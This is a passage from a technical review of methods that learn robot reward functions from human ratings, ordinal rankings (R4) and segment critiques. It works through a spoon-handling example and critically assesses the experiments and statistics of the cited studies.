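In the spoon example, suppose the person rates A and B bad, C neutral and D good. The hidden returns are 1.4 and 1.5 for the bad trajectories, 3.0 for the neutral one and 3.6 for the good one, so the step from bad to neutral is more than twice as large as the step from neutral to good. A least-squares fit of a weighted sum plus a constant to the codes 0, 0, 1 and 2 gives weights of 2.57 for clearance and 1.63 for speed, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. The true ratio is 3 to 1. Codes of 0, 0, 1.5 and 2.1, which are spaced more like the hidden returns, would give a ratio of 2.8 to 1.

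This error could change what the robot does. A fast trajectory with clearance 0.6 and speed 0.9 is worth 2.7 to the person, less than C's 3.0, but the robot with the distorted weights would rank it above C and pass closer to the pan.

El Asri and colleagues' simulations could not reveal this problem, because their simulated judges satisfied the assumption. Each judge took the true return, which ranged from 0 to 10, added noise and rounded to a whole number. The rounding did little harm, since it added only about a twelfth as much variance as the noise in their main test.

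Their test with real ratings used a telephone-style system for booking appointments, not a robot. Users rated 1,734 dialogues from 1 to 10. The researchers fitted these ratings with an ordinal logistic regression, which learns cut-offs between ratings instead of assuming equal steps. They used the model to score simulated dialogues and learned the reward from those scores. The learned policy shortened the average dialogue from 6.5 turns to 4.8 and raised predicted satisfaction from 8.27 to 8.45, but task completion fell from 0.88 to 0.79.

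### How the class boundaries work

White and colleagues apply the idea of cut-offs to the reward model itself. Their method, rating-based reinforcement learning, has four steps.

First, the reward model predicts a return $\hat{R}$ for each rated segment, and the algorithm rescales these predictions to run from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde{R}(\sigma) = \frac{\hat{R}(\sigma) - \hat{R}_{\min}}{\hat{R}_{\max} - \hat{R}_{\min}}$$

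If the reward model has the correct weights, A gets 0, B gets 0.045, C gets 0.727 and D gets 1.

Next, the algorithm sets the boundaries between classes so that each class contains as many segments as the person put in it. The person rated two trajectories bad, one neutral and one good. The algorithm therefore sorts the predicted returns and puts the first boundary halfway between the second and third, and the other halfway between the third and fourth:

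$$\bar{R}_1 = \frac{0.045 + 0.727}{2} = 0.386, \qquad \bar{R}_2 = \frac{0.727 + 1}{2} = 0.864$$

The outer boundaries are $\bar{R}_0 = 0$ and $\bar{R}_3 = 1$. The position of each inner boundary in the sorted list depends only on the class sizes, so if a strict rater calls most trajectories bad, the boundary above the bad class is higher up the list. If the reward model is wrong, each interval still contains the right number of trajectories but may contain the wrong ones.

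The third step measures how well each predicted return fits each of the $n$ rating classes, then converts these fits, $f_i$, into probabilities:

$$f_i = k\,(\tilde{R} - \bar{R}_i)(\bar{R}_{i+1} - \tilde{R}), \qquad Q_\sigma(i) = \frac{e^{f_i}}{e^{f_0} + \dots + e^{f_{n-1}}}$$

When the return lies inside a class's interval, both brackets are positive, so $f_i$ is positive and that class gets the highest probability. At a boundary, the two neighbouring classes are equally likely. The parameter $k$ expresses how reliable the ratings are, much as β does for comparisons. At $k = 0$ every class is equally likely. White and colleagues illustrate the formula with $k = 30$, which gives these probabilities in the spoon example:

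| Trajectory | Normalised return | Bad | Neutral | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.045 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.727 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| D | 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Finally, training adjusts the reward model to lower the same kind of cross-entropy loss as for comparisons, now with rating classes as the possible answers:

$$L = -\sum_{\sigma} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \mu_\sigma(i) \log Q_\sigma(i)$$

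Here $\mu_\sigma(i)$ is 1 for the class the person chose and 0 for the others. With the correct weights, the loss for the four ratings is 0.16. With the weights swapped, to 1 for clearance and 3 for speed, the model puts C at the bottom of the scale and A in the neutral interval, and the loss is 9.7.

The method still relies on some assumptions about spacing. Weights of 2 for clearance and 1 for speed would put C at 0.60, closer to the middle of the neutral interval, and lower the loss to 0.03. Training would therefore favour those weights over the true ones, and Kharyal and colleagues prove that the true reward function can fail to minimise this loss. The same weights also give A and B equal returns, and the loss does nothing to separate them because the person rated both bad. White and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't try to distinguish segments within a class, and suggest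 using ratings for fast early learning and comparisons for refinement.

### How many classes to use

White and colleagues first tested the method in simulation on the two-legged Walker and the four-legged Quadruped. A simulated rater assigned each segment to a class by comparing its true return with evenly spaced thresholds, without error. With 1,000 ratings, Walker did better as the number of classes increased, and with five or six it outperformed a Walker trained on comparisons. With 2,000 ratings, Quadruped outperformed its comparison-trained counterpart when there were two or three classes, but it did worse as the number increased.

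Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern when they ran the original method again as a baseline. These are the average true returns over ten runs:

| Task | 3 classes | 4 classes | 5 classes | 6 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 633 | 606 | 723 | 798 |
| Quadruped | 454 | 308 | 228 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah | 163 | 239 | 205 | 235 |

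White and colleagues suspect that their evenly spaced thresholds were a poor fit for Quadruped. Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, blame class imbalance. The person, or here the simulated rater, usually gives ratings early in training, when the robot acts almost at random, so some classes get many examples and others get almost none. If 2% of 2,000 ratings are good, the reward model has only 40 examples of good behavior, and the loss comes mostly from the other 1,960. Splitting the higher ratings into more classes leaves even fewer examples per class. Later ratings can be unbalanced too, because a policy that has settled into one way of moving produces segments of similar quality.

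Imbalance may not be the whole explanation. When Rose and colleagues trained on Quadruped with two and six classes, six classes did better at all five values of $k$ they tried, from 0.1 to 10. At $k = 1$, the average return was 478 with six classes and 149 with two, although the standard error for six classes was 138. So the results on Quadruped depend on the training settings as well as the task.

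The formula gives one reason to expect this. Adding classes makes the intervals narrower, so a fixed $k$ implies a less reliable rater. With three equal classes and $k = 30$, a return at the midpoint of the scale gets the middle class with probability 0.93. With six equal classes, a return at the midpoint of the third interval gets that class with probability only 0.52. To keep the same separation between neighbouring classes, $k$ would have to grow with the square of the number of classes.

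Human raters also have to remember what each class means, which constrains the number of classes. One of the researchers who developed the method rated segments of Cheetah, a simulated running robot, with every number of classes from two to eight. Results were better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. The test used one expert rater and three runs per setting, so it is better evidence against using two or eight classes than for any particular number in between. Kharyal and colleagues also found that the method performs worse when the number of classes is outside the best range.

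### The study with twenty people

White and colleagues also tested ratings against comparisons with 20 people who had never worked with these simulated robots. Seven taught Cheetah to run, seven taught Swimmer to swim, and six taught the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order, with a break between. The clips lasted one to two seconds. The robot learned while the person answered and continued training afterward.

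The study's ratings had only two classes, good and bad, so a rating could carry no more information than a comparison. The results don't show whether a finer scale would have helped.

People gave an average of 14.03 ratings a minute, against 8.7 comparisons, so a comparison took about 60% longer than a rating. On Cheetah it took more than twice as long, which the researchers attribute to pairs of very similar clips. But each comparison shows two clips, so people got through 17.4 clips a minute when comparing, more than when rating.

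Ratings had a clearer advantage in the questionnaires. Participants found comparisons more demanding and difficult, and felt more insecure and discouraged while making them. When asked to compare the two methods directly, they also thought they had done the task more successfully with ratings. They nevertheless liked the two methods equally, and one person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging. The researchers report medians and quartiles for these answers but no significance tests.

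It is much less clear that ratings produced better robots. White and colleagues say ratings performed similarly to or better than comparisons. On Cheetah the averages were similar, but one participant's ratings produced a robot with a final return below −10, while most other runs ended above 20. The Hopper backflip had no true reward to measure against, so the researchers watched videos of the best policies. Both methods learned a backflip, and the researchers thought the one from ratings looked closer to what they wanted.

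The researchers then looked at only the top three participants on Cheetah and Swimmer, arguing that some people had probably not understood the task. Among these participants, ratings consistently beat comparisons. That argument would justify leaving out the one very poor run on Cheetah, but keeping the top three leaves out four of the seven people on each task. Choosing people by their results can also create a difference where none exists. If results follow a normal distribution, the best three of seven average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. So if the researchers picked the best three separately for each method, the selection would favour the method with more variable results, even when both methods had the same mean. Excluding people who failed a test of the instructions, before anyone saw their robots, would avoid this problem.

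One of the researchers, again acting as the expert, also trained Cheetah and Swimmer with both methods. Ratings did better on both tasks, but each combination of task and method was run only once. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that rating short clips feels easier than comparing them, but weak evidence that ratings train a better robot.

### Changes to the method in 2025

The same research group published three papers in 2025 aimed at improving the method. Two used only ratings simulated from the true reward, so their results don't show how well the changes work when human raters are inconsistent or their standards drift over a session.

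Rose and colleagues tuned eight parts of the method, including $k$, the class-probability formula and the structure of the neural network. With the original formula, $k = 1$ gave the highest average return in four of six combinations of task and number of classes. This is much softer than $k = 30$. In the spoon example, it would lower the probability that C is neutral from 0.92 to 0.38, barely above the 0.33 expected from guessing.

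They also tried a class-probability formula based on the distance from the midpoint $m_i$ of each interval:

$$Q_\sigma(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde{R}(\sigma) - m_i)^2}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-k(\tilde{R}(\sigma) - m_j)^2}}$$

The two formulas are more closely related than they look. If $w_i$ is the width of the interval, the original exponent $f_i$ is equal to

$$-k(\tilde{R} - m_i)^2 + \frac{k w_i^2}{4}$$

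The original formula therefore gives wider classes extra weight, which makes neighbouring classes equally likely at their shared boundary. Without this weight, neutral and good become equally likely at 0.778 in the spoon example, although the boundary is at 0.864. A trajectory at 0.80 would lie in the neutral interval but count as more likely good than neutral. Rose and colleagues nevertheless found that the new formula gave steadier results on Cheetah when they made the simulated rater stricter or more lenient.

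Their final version combined $k = 1$ with ordinary changes to the neural network and its training. With two classes, it did better than the original on Walker and Quadruped, and much better on Cheetah. Changing the network's activation function raised the return on Cheetah from 130 to almost 300. But results without a given change varied a lot between tests. In the test of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, the original formula scored 584 without dropout on Cheetah with two classes. That variation is larger than most of the gains, many of which came from only three to five runs. The researchers describe the paper as work in progress.

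Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, brought back regression and combined it with classification. They argue that cross-entropy treats the classes as unrelated, so that mistaking a 3 for a 4 adds as much to the loss as mistaking it for a 1. That would be true of an ordinary classifier with a separate output for each class, but here one predicted return determines all the probabilities, which puts the classes in order. With C's return at 0.727 and $k = 30$, the loss would be 2.6 if the person had rated C good and 8.9 if they had rated it bad.

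The regression part gives each segment a target return that depends on its class number $y$, with 0 for the lowest class. For a segment of $T$ steps, the target is

$$\log(1 + \alpha T y)$$

The researchers set α to 0.5. They chose a logarithm to keep training stable when most early ratings are low. The logarithm replaces equal steps with steps that shrink quickly. For 50-step segments with three classes, the targets are 0, 3.3 and 3.9, so moving from bad to neutral counts for almost five times as much as moving from neutral to good. The first step is also larger in the spoon example, but another person's returns could have the opposite pattern.

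The combined loss learns how much weight to give each part:

$$L = \frac{L_{\text{class}}}{2\lambda_c^2} + \log \lambda_c + \frac{L_{\text{reg}}}{2\lambda_r^2} + \log \lambda_r$$

A smaller λ gives its part of the loss more weight, and the logarithms keep both λ values from growing without limit. The best value of $\lambda_c^2$ for a given classification loss is the loss itself, and the same holds for regression. When both are at their best values, halving either loss lowers the total by the same amount, so a loss with large numbers doesn't automatically dominate.

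The researchers tested the combination on six simulated tasks with 2,000 simulated ratings per setting and two to six classes. It consistently outperformed the original method over ten runs. With a suitable number of classes, it also outperformed a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that had access to the true reward. That last comparison favors the rating method because it uses the best number of classes for each task, which a designer without the true reward couldn't identify in advance. Learned weights did better than fixed equal weights or either part alone, with a few small exceptions.

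Both of these papers change how ratings train the reward model. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* also uses the ratings to train the policy directly. The algorithm stores the rated segments by class and treats every class except the highest as a degree of failure. It then measures how far the robot's current behaviour is from each failed class using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Training pushes the policy away from these classes, with a weight that starts at 1 for the lowest class and halves for each class above it. The published formula has the opposite sign, which would pull the policy towards failure, but the explanation in the text makes the intention clear.

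Pushing the robot away from a whole class of trajectories can also discourage the good behavior in them. In the spoon example, the algorithm would push the robot away from C because it was rated only neutral, even though C stays as far from the pan as D does.

The method beat the original in 22 of 24 combinations of task and number of classes. It did slightly worse on Finger-spin and Quadruped with three classes, where the researchers suspect the lower classes were too broad to give useful directions. The largest reported gain, 226% on Quadruped with five classes, is probably a copying error, because its score and standard error (742.05 and 50.99) are identical to those for Walker with four classes. The other gains range from 3% to 60%, and several are smaller than the standard error of the original method's score.

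## Ratings treated only as an order

Class boundaries remove the assumption of equal steps, but the boundary-based loss still depends on where a return lies within its interval. Kharyal and colleagues designed Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4) to use only the order of the classes, so a trajectory rated good should have a higher return than one rated neutral, by any margin. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) gives the usual reason for trusting only the order: people struggle to assign numerical scores but can rank things reliably.

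### How R4 learns from ranks

Each training step has four parts:

1. The algorithm draws one trajectory at random from each rating class.
2. The reward model predicts the return of each trajectory.
3. The algorithm ranks the predicted returns, from 0 for the lowest to $n-1$ for the highest.
4. Training adjusts the reward model to bring each rank $\hat{R}(\tau_i)$ closer to the person's rating $c(\tau_i)$.

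The loss is the mean squared difference between ranks and ratings:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(\hat{R}(\tau_i) - c(\tau_i)\big)^2$$

Each draw contains exactly one trajectory from each class, so a reward model that orders them correctly produces ranks that match the ratings, and the loss is zero. In Kharyal and colleagues' example, three trajectories are rated 1, 2 and 0, but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, so the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3.

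The spoon example can produce the same numbers. Suppose the algorithm draws C (neutral), D (good) and A (bad), and the reward model has the weights backwards, with 1 for clearance and 3 for speed. The model predicts returns of 1.8, 3.6 and 2.6, respectively, which ranks A above C.

Kharyal and colleagues use 64 draws for each update. Even a rare class appears in every draw, so the many bad trajectories from early training can't outweigh the few good ones, as they can in the boundary-based method. But if a class contains only one trajectory, that trajectory appears in all 64 draws, so one careless rating can badly distort the learned reward.

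### Soft ranks

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the model using the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the model changes. Ordinary ranks, called hard ranks, don't provide a useful gradient. If the clearance weight rises from 1 to 1.1, C's predicted return rises to 1.89 and A's to 2.62, but A still ranks above C and the loss stays at 2/3. The gradient is zero everywhere except at ties, where the ranks jump and the gradient is undefined.

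R4 therefore uses the soft ranks from *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020), which change smoothly with the returns. Three trajectories have six possible orders, and the six lists of ranks are the corners of a flat hexagon in three-dimensional space. The method divides the three returns by a smoothing parameter ε, treats the results as the coordinates of a point, and finds the nearest point on or inside the hexagon. The coordinates of that nearest point are the soft ranks. Widely spaced returns land on a corner and get their ordinary ranks. Returns that are close together land on an edge or inside the hexagon, where a small change in the returns moves the point.

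With ε = 1, the value Kharyal and colleagues used in their main experiments, the example becomes:

| Trajectory | Rating | Predicted return | Hard rank | Soft rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.13 |
| D | 2 | 3.6 | 2 | 1.93 |
| A | 0 | 2.6 | 1 | 0.93 |

The loss is now 0.54, and it falls if C's return goes up or A's goes down. Training therefore raises the clearance weight and lowers the speed weight.

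Soft ranks can also have zero gradient. Blondel and colleagues prove that soft ranks equal hard ranks once every gap between neighbouring returns is at least ε. If the backward weights were 1.5 and 4.5, the gaps would be 1.2 and 1.5, and this draw would give no gradient even though the order is wrong. The choice of ε relative to the size of the returns matters. On a simulated task of balancing a double pendulum, 83% of Kharyal and colleagues' runs with ε between 0.065 and 1 produced a successful policy.

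Some evidence from outside robotics supports including the ranking step. Blondel and colleagues trained linear models to predict rankings on 21 datasets, with and without soft ranks. Soft ranks improved results on 15 datasets, made little difference on four and worsened them on two.

### What the theorems guarantee

Kharyal and colleagues' main theorem has four assumptions. A fixed reward function determines the person's returns. The person rates without error, so every trajectory in a higher class has a higher true return. The reward model can represent the true reward function. Finally, the ranking step gives exact ranks.

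Under these assumptions, a reward function minimises the loss exactly when it puts every pair of trajectories from different classes in the right order. The solution set is "complete" because it contains every reward function that fits the ratings, including the true one, and "minimal" because it contains no others. If a reward function orders these pairs correctly, ranks and ratings match in every draw, so the loss is zero. Conversely, if the loss is zero, every draw is in the right order. Since any two trajectories from different classes can appear in the same draw, every such pair must then be in the right order.

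The boundary-based method has no such guarantee. For a class in the middle of the scale, its loss is lowest when the predicted returns are near the midpoint of the interval. In the lowest and highest classes, the loss pushes returns towards the ends of the scale. Kharyal and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true reward function puts every trajectory in a class slightly above the midpoint. Training can then lower the loss by moving the learned reward away from the true one, as in the spoon example, where weights of 2 and 1 had a lower loss than the true weights of 3 and 1. Both pairs of weights are acceptable under R4, because both give the right order.

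But a minimal set can be very large. If both weights are positive, R4 learns no more about the weights from the four spoon ratings than it would from a single choice of C over A. Other trajectories would narrow down the weights, but the theorem doesn't specify how quickly.

The reward functions in the set can also lead to different behaviour. Suppose the robot can follow C for certain, or try a riskier motion that turns out like D half the time and like A the other half. Under the true weights, C is worth 3.0 and the gamble averages 2.5. Under equal weights of 1, which also fit all four ratings, C is worth 1.2 and the gamble averages 1.4. With equal weights, the robot would therefore take the gamble and pass too close to the pan half the time.

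This is a general problem with learning from order alone. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which reward functions fit different kinds of data equally well, even when the data is unlimited. It shows that error-free comparisons are not enough to find the best policy when actions have uncertain outcomes. Comparisons with Bradley–Terry errors provide more information, because the error rate depends on how far apart the two returns are.

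A second theorem holds even when the soft ranks are off by up to 0.45 of a place with three classes, or 0.31 with ten. No continuous ranking can stay within that limit for every set of returns, because it gives two nearly equal returns nearly equal ranks, which puts each about half a place off. The guarantee therefore covers only reward models that keep the drawn returns far enough apart.

### What survives when ratings are noisy

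Kharyal and colleagues also consider a person who makes mistakes. If $\mu(\tau)$ is the average rating that the person would give a trajectory, the expected squared error for that trajectory is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{R}(\tau) - c(\tau))^2\big] = (\hat{R}(\tau) - \mu(\tau))^2 + \mathrm{Var}(c(\tau))$$

The reward model can't affect the variance, so the best it can do is match the average rating. The order stays correct as long as better classes get higher ratings on average, no matter how often individual ratings are wrong. If a bias reversed the order of the averages, the model would learn the wrong order.

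This analysis leaves out how R4 draws trajectories. Suppose 95 trajectories are bad and five are good, and the person mislabels 5% of each group. About five bad trajectories then end up in the good class, so roughly half of the draws from that class are bad trajectories. People also usually rate each trajectory only once, so the reward model has to average over similar trajectories instead of repeated ratings.

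In a test on the double pendulum, the researchers moved a share of the ratings up or down by one class at random. R4 with 80% of ratings moved did about as well as the boundary-based method with 10%. That is impressive, but averaging works best on errors like these, which are equally likely in both directions. A person whose standards drift upwards during a session makes errors mostly in one direction.

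### Results with simulated ratings

The offline experiments used three simulated tasks: Reacher (an arm that moves its tip to a target), the double pendulum and Half Cheetah. The trajectories came from a robot trained on the true reward, so they included examples of good behaviour, which a designer without a reward function might not have. A simulated rater sorted the trajectories into four or six classes without error. Over five runs, R4 averaged higher returns than the boundary-based method on all three tasks, with 3,638 against 1,746 on Half Cheetah. On each task, R4's advantage was significant at the 0.05 level on only one of two measures, final return or speed of learning.

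The online experiments used six tasks and added three methods that learn from comparisons: PEBBLE, SURF and QPA. Every method got the same number of answers, so the comparison methods would have required a person to watch twice as many clips. These are the average final returns:

| Task | R4 | Boundary-based ratings | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Walker-stand | 594 | 239 | 293 |
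| Cheetah-run | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Quadruped-walk | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Quadruped-run | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid-stand | 537 | 5 | 30 |

Kharyal and colleagues report significantly higher final returns than every other method on four tasks (all but the two Quadruped tasks), and significantly faster learning than all of them on three. They set the significance threshold at p < 0.0125 to allow for four comparisons per task, but in their tables the differences in learning speed meet it against all four methods only on Humanoid-stand.

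The p-values for final returns also look too small. On Walker-walk, R4 and QPA had standard deviations of 173 and 199, so with five runs each, a gap of 110 between their averages would give a p-value of about 0.4. Getting the reported value of 0.005 would take about 50 results per method, which suggests that the test counted several results from the same run as independent. R4 still has the higher average on five of the six tasks, and the gap on Humanoid-stand is very large.

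The simulated rater was also unusually capable. For the first 40 ratings it used up to 17 classes, many of them for poor behaviour, and it never made a mistake. R4 chose clips in its own way and collected more ratings early in training. Removing both features made little difference on two of the three tasks tested, and adding them to the other methods didn't improve those methods.

The method whose learned reward ranked trajectories most accurately didn't always produce the best policy. The researchers measured how similarly the learned and true rewards ranked trajectories from training, on a scale from −1 to 1. R4 scored highest on Walker-walk and Humanoid-stand. On Cheetah-run, it scored 0.60 while the three comparison methods scored between 0.81 and 0.88, yet R4 produced the best policy. Agreement across all the trajectories may matter less than agreement on the ones that lead the robot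 towards better behaviour.

### Eight people and their own scales

Kharyal and colleagues then tested R4 with eight people, six of whom had expertise in AI or machine learning. Seven rated clips of Reacher and six rated clips of Hopper, where the task was to hop forward. The researchers trained reward models on 100 ratings from each person for each task. R4 did significantly better than the boundary-based method on both tasks, with average final returns of −28 against −45 on Reacher and 1,410 against 724 on Hopper.

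The instructions probably made the ratings more consistent. They told participants that a Hopper that falls immediately is worst, one hop is better, and several hops without falling are best. Participants still gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns, and some used certain classes only once.

Participants chose their own number of classes, between 4 and 12, and could extend the scale as they went, for example by rating a clip −1 if it was worse than one they had already rated 0. R4 can handle such changes easily because it uses only the order of the classes, so adding one at the bottom only shifts the numbering. Raters can also merge classes. In the online experiments, the simulated rater started with several classes for poor clips and merged them as the robot improved.

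Dynamic classes help when people change their scale openly, but not when someone's idea of a 7 drifts without their noticing. R4 would still rank an early 7 above a late 6, even if the late clip was better.

Participants reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The first three participants didn't take the survey because the researchers introduced it partway through the study. The score suggests that rating was easy, but not that it was easier than comparing, since nobody in the study made comparisons.

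### Whether "both are bad" reaches the reward

White and colleagues' frustrated user can rate both A and B as bad, but neither method includes this information in the learned reward.

R4 uses only the five pairwise orders implied by the ratings of the four spoon trajectories, which a person could also have given through comparisons. If a strict person rates A and B bad and C and D neutral, while a lenient person rates A and B neutral and C and D good, R4 learns the same thing from both.

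If the person rates every trajectory bad, R4 learns nothing, because there is only one class, so each draw contains one trajectory and its rank is always 0. A comparison between two of those trajectories would have been more useful. The simulated rater avoided this problem by dividing poor behaviour into many classes, which in effect gave R4 comparisons between bad trajectories.

The equations show where the level disappears. When the returns $G_i$ in a draw are close together, Blondel and colleagues' soft ranks, numbered from 0, are

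$$\hat{R}_i = \frac{G_i - \bar{G}}{\varepsilon} + \frac{n-1}{2}$$

where $\bar{G}$ is the average return in the draw. Adding 10 to every return also adds 10 to the average, so the soft ranks stay the same. The same holds for returns that are further apart.

The boundary-based method loses the level when it rescales returns to run from 0 to 1. Adding a constant $b$ to every predicted return gives

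$$\frac{(\hat{R}(\sigma) + b) - (\hat{R}_{\min} + b)}{(\hat{R}_{\max} + b) - (\hat{R}_{\min} + b)} = \tilde{R}(\sigma)$$

The best trajectory in a set always gets a rescaled return of 1, even if the person rated the whole set bad.

Since the order of the ratings doesn't set the overall level of the rewards, something else must. R4's training includes a small penalty on large rewards, which favours rewards centred near zero, so a bad trajectory can easily get a positive return.

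Clips of different lengths are a partial exception. Some Hopper clips ended early because the robot fell. Without discounting, adding 1 to every reward adds 20 to the return of a 20-step fall and 200 to the return of a 200-step run of hops, which can change their order. Ratings of such clips therefore constrain the constant in R4, but they reflect whether continuing is worth more than stopping early, not whether the person was satisfied.

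Skalse and colleagues' analysis suggests one way to keep the level of a rating. Comparing a trajectory with an empty one, whose return is zero, shows whether the trajectory's return is positive or negative. A designer could therefore treat "bad" as meaning "worse than an empty trajectory". This would put the judgment into the reward, but only if people use the word that way.

Another option is to keep the level next to the reward. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, model ratings with cutpoints $\psi_k$ on the same scale as the return. The probability of the $k$th class is

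$$P(y = k) = F(\psi_k - R(\xi)) - F(\psi_{k-1} - R(\xi))$$

where $F$ is the logistic function and $R(\xi)$ is the trajectory's return. Adding 10 to every return and every cutpoint changes nothing, so the reward alone still has no absolute level, and Baur and colleagues themselves describe ratings as ordinal information without an absolute judgment. But a robot that kept the cutpoints could predict that a person would call its best plan bad, and stop or ask for help.

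The same information is available after training with R4. Under the true weights, the bad spoon trajectories have returns of 1.4 and 1.5 and the neutral one has 3.0, so the line between bad and neutral is somewhere between 1.5 and 3.0. If a new plan had a return of 1.2, the robot could tell that it was probably bad. The designer would have to save the rated trajectories so that the robot could check new plans against them.

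As with comparisons, the missing level does no harm when all attempts have the same length. But it weakens White and colleagues' argument that absolute judgments help a robot avoid getting stuck on mediocre behaviour, because the reward that the robot maximises doesn't reflect those judgments. Ratings could still help by linking clips from different stages of training. A clip rated good late in training ranks above every clip rated bad since the beginning, whereas comparisons between similar recent clips might never link late clips to early ones.

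## Critiques that say which parts were good or bad

When a person rates a whole trajectory, the algorithm has to infer which parts led to the rating, a problem called credit assignment. If a robot arm lifts a spoon smoothly but swings it too close to the pan, a bad rating counts as much against the lift as against the swing.

A reward model can eventually solve this problem from ratings alone. If trajectories that pass near the pan get low ratings however the arm lifts the spoon, the model learns to attribute the low ratings to passing near the pan rather than to the lift. But that takes many trajectories, whereas a person giving a segment critique can mark the swing directly.

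### How little one label says about each moment

MacGlashan, Gopalan and colleagues, in *Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model the difference. They assume that the person privately judges each step $i$ as good ($x_i = 1$) or bad ($x_i = -1$), and then calls the whole trajectory good with probability

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\varphi \sum_i x_i}}$$

where $\varphi$ sets how closely the overall label follows the majority of the steps. Take a trajectory of ten steps, each equally likely to be good or bad, with $\varphi = 1$. If the person calls the trajectory bad, the chance that any particular step was bad rises only from 50% to 61%. That is about 0.04 bits of information per step. A reliable mark on the step itself would give a full bit.

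Their algorithm alternates between estimating the private judgments from the current reward function and adjusting the reward function to fit them. Where the person has marked a step, it uses the mark instead of an estimate. The researchers tried it on one eight-step path in a grid world, a simple map of cells. The path reached the goal but crossed a forbidden cell, so they labelled the path good and that step bad. The robot learned to reach the goal while avoiding forbidden cells. This single hand-made example doesn't show how often the method works.

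Successful attempts also need credit assignment. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a progress model detected hesitation, wrong grasps and movement in the wrong direction in real-robot attempts that succeeded after a person stepped in. A training rule that gives every action credit for the final outcome, such as one of the baselines in *Temporal GRPO* (2026), would reward those mistakes.

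### From flagged runs to a reward function

In *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher* (2007), Argall, Browning and Veloso let a teacher flag parts of a robot's run. The teacher first showed a simulated robot how to intercept a ball, then watched its attempts. The robot chose each action by copying the one from the most similar moment in the demonstrations. When the teacher flagged a stretch as poor, the algorithm made the robot less likely to reuse the examples it had copied there. The critiques made the robot more successful and more efficient.

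This method changes the policy directly and never estimates what the teacher wants. Cui and Niekum use critiques to learn a reward function instead, which the robot can also apply in situations that nobody has critiqued. They assume that "good" means the action was the best one available. Let $Q(s, a)$ be the return the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. Under a candidate reward function $R$, the chance that the person labels the action good is

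$$P(\text{good} \mid R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q(s,a')}}, \qquad P(\text{bad} \mid R) = 1 - P(\text{good} \mid R)$$

The sum runs over all the actions the robot could have taken, and $\alpha$ serves as the rationality coefficient. The algorithm multiplies together the first probability for each step in a good segment and the second probability for each step in a bad segment to measure how well $R$ explains the critique.

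If the robot had only two possible actions, calling one bad would be the same as preferring the other, and the formula would reduce to Bradley–Terry with $Q$ in place of the return. With more actions, the two labels carry different amounts of information. If four actions are equally likely to be the best one, "good" identifies the best action and provides 2 bits, while "bad" rules out one action and provides 0.42 bits. Cui and Niekum expected their method to learn more slowly per round than one that asks for demonstrations, because most actions in most states are not the best.

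The robot chooses which trajectory to show in four steps:

1. It draws a sample of reward functions that fit the critiques so far.
2. For each one, it works out the best policy and the trajectory that policy would produce. Each candidate trajectory therefore pursues a single goal, which makes it easier for a person to judge than a string of separately chosen actions.
3. For each step of a candidate, it estimates how likely each label is and how far that label would shift its beliefs.
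4. It adds up the expected shifts along each candidate and shows the person the one with the highest total.

For a single step, the expected shift is

$$G(s,a) = P(\text{good})\,D(B^{+} \,\|\, B) + P(\text{bad})\,D(B^{-} \,\|\, B)$$

Here $B$ is the robot's current belief about the reward function, $B^{+}$ and $B^{-}$ are its beliefs after each label, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is another way to write the expected drop in uncertainty that Wilde and colleagues use to choose slider questions. Weighting by probability matters because a label that is very unlikely under the robot's current belief would change that belief greatly but will almost never be given. When the algorithm scores a later step, it assumes that the earlier steps got their expected labels. Later scores depend on more of these assumptions, so each step counts for 10% less than the one before.

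### What the simulated critic showed

Cui and Niekum tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a robot moved around 8×8 grids whose cells had 8, 16, 32 or 48 features with random weights. In the other, it learned where to place an object relative to two others on a table. They ran each setting 100 times. A program that knew the true reward function took the place of a person and labelled every step correctly.

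The critic needed only two cuts, on average, to label an eight-step trajectory in the grids. The method's main attraction is that two cuts produce eight labels. However, these labels carry less information than eight separate answers would, because two cuts can produce only 42 different patterns of good and bad, which is 5.4 bits instead of 8.

Cui and Niekum compared the method with randomly chosen trajectories and with asking for the best action in each of the eight states where the robot is least certain. On the hardest grids, critiques beat random trajectories by a wide margin in each round and slowly caught up with the requests for actions. Critiques did best per unit of effort, but the researchers counted one cut as the same effort as demonstrating one action and didn't count the time spent watching. A person may need to replay a motion several times to find the step where it went wrong.

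On the placing task, critiques outperformed the other two methods after five rounds. Part of that advantage came from one of the four reward functions, which made several actions equally good in some states. The method based on requesting actions couldn't identify all of them.

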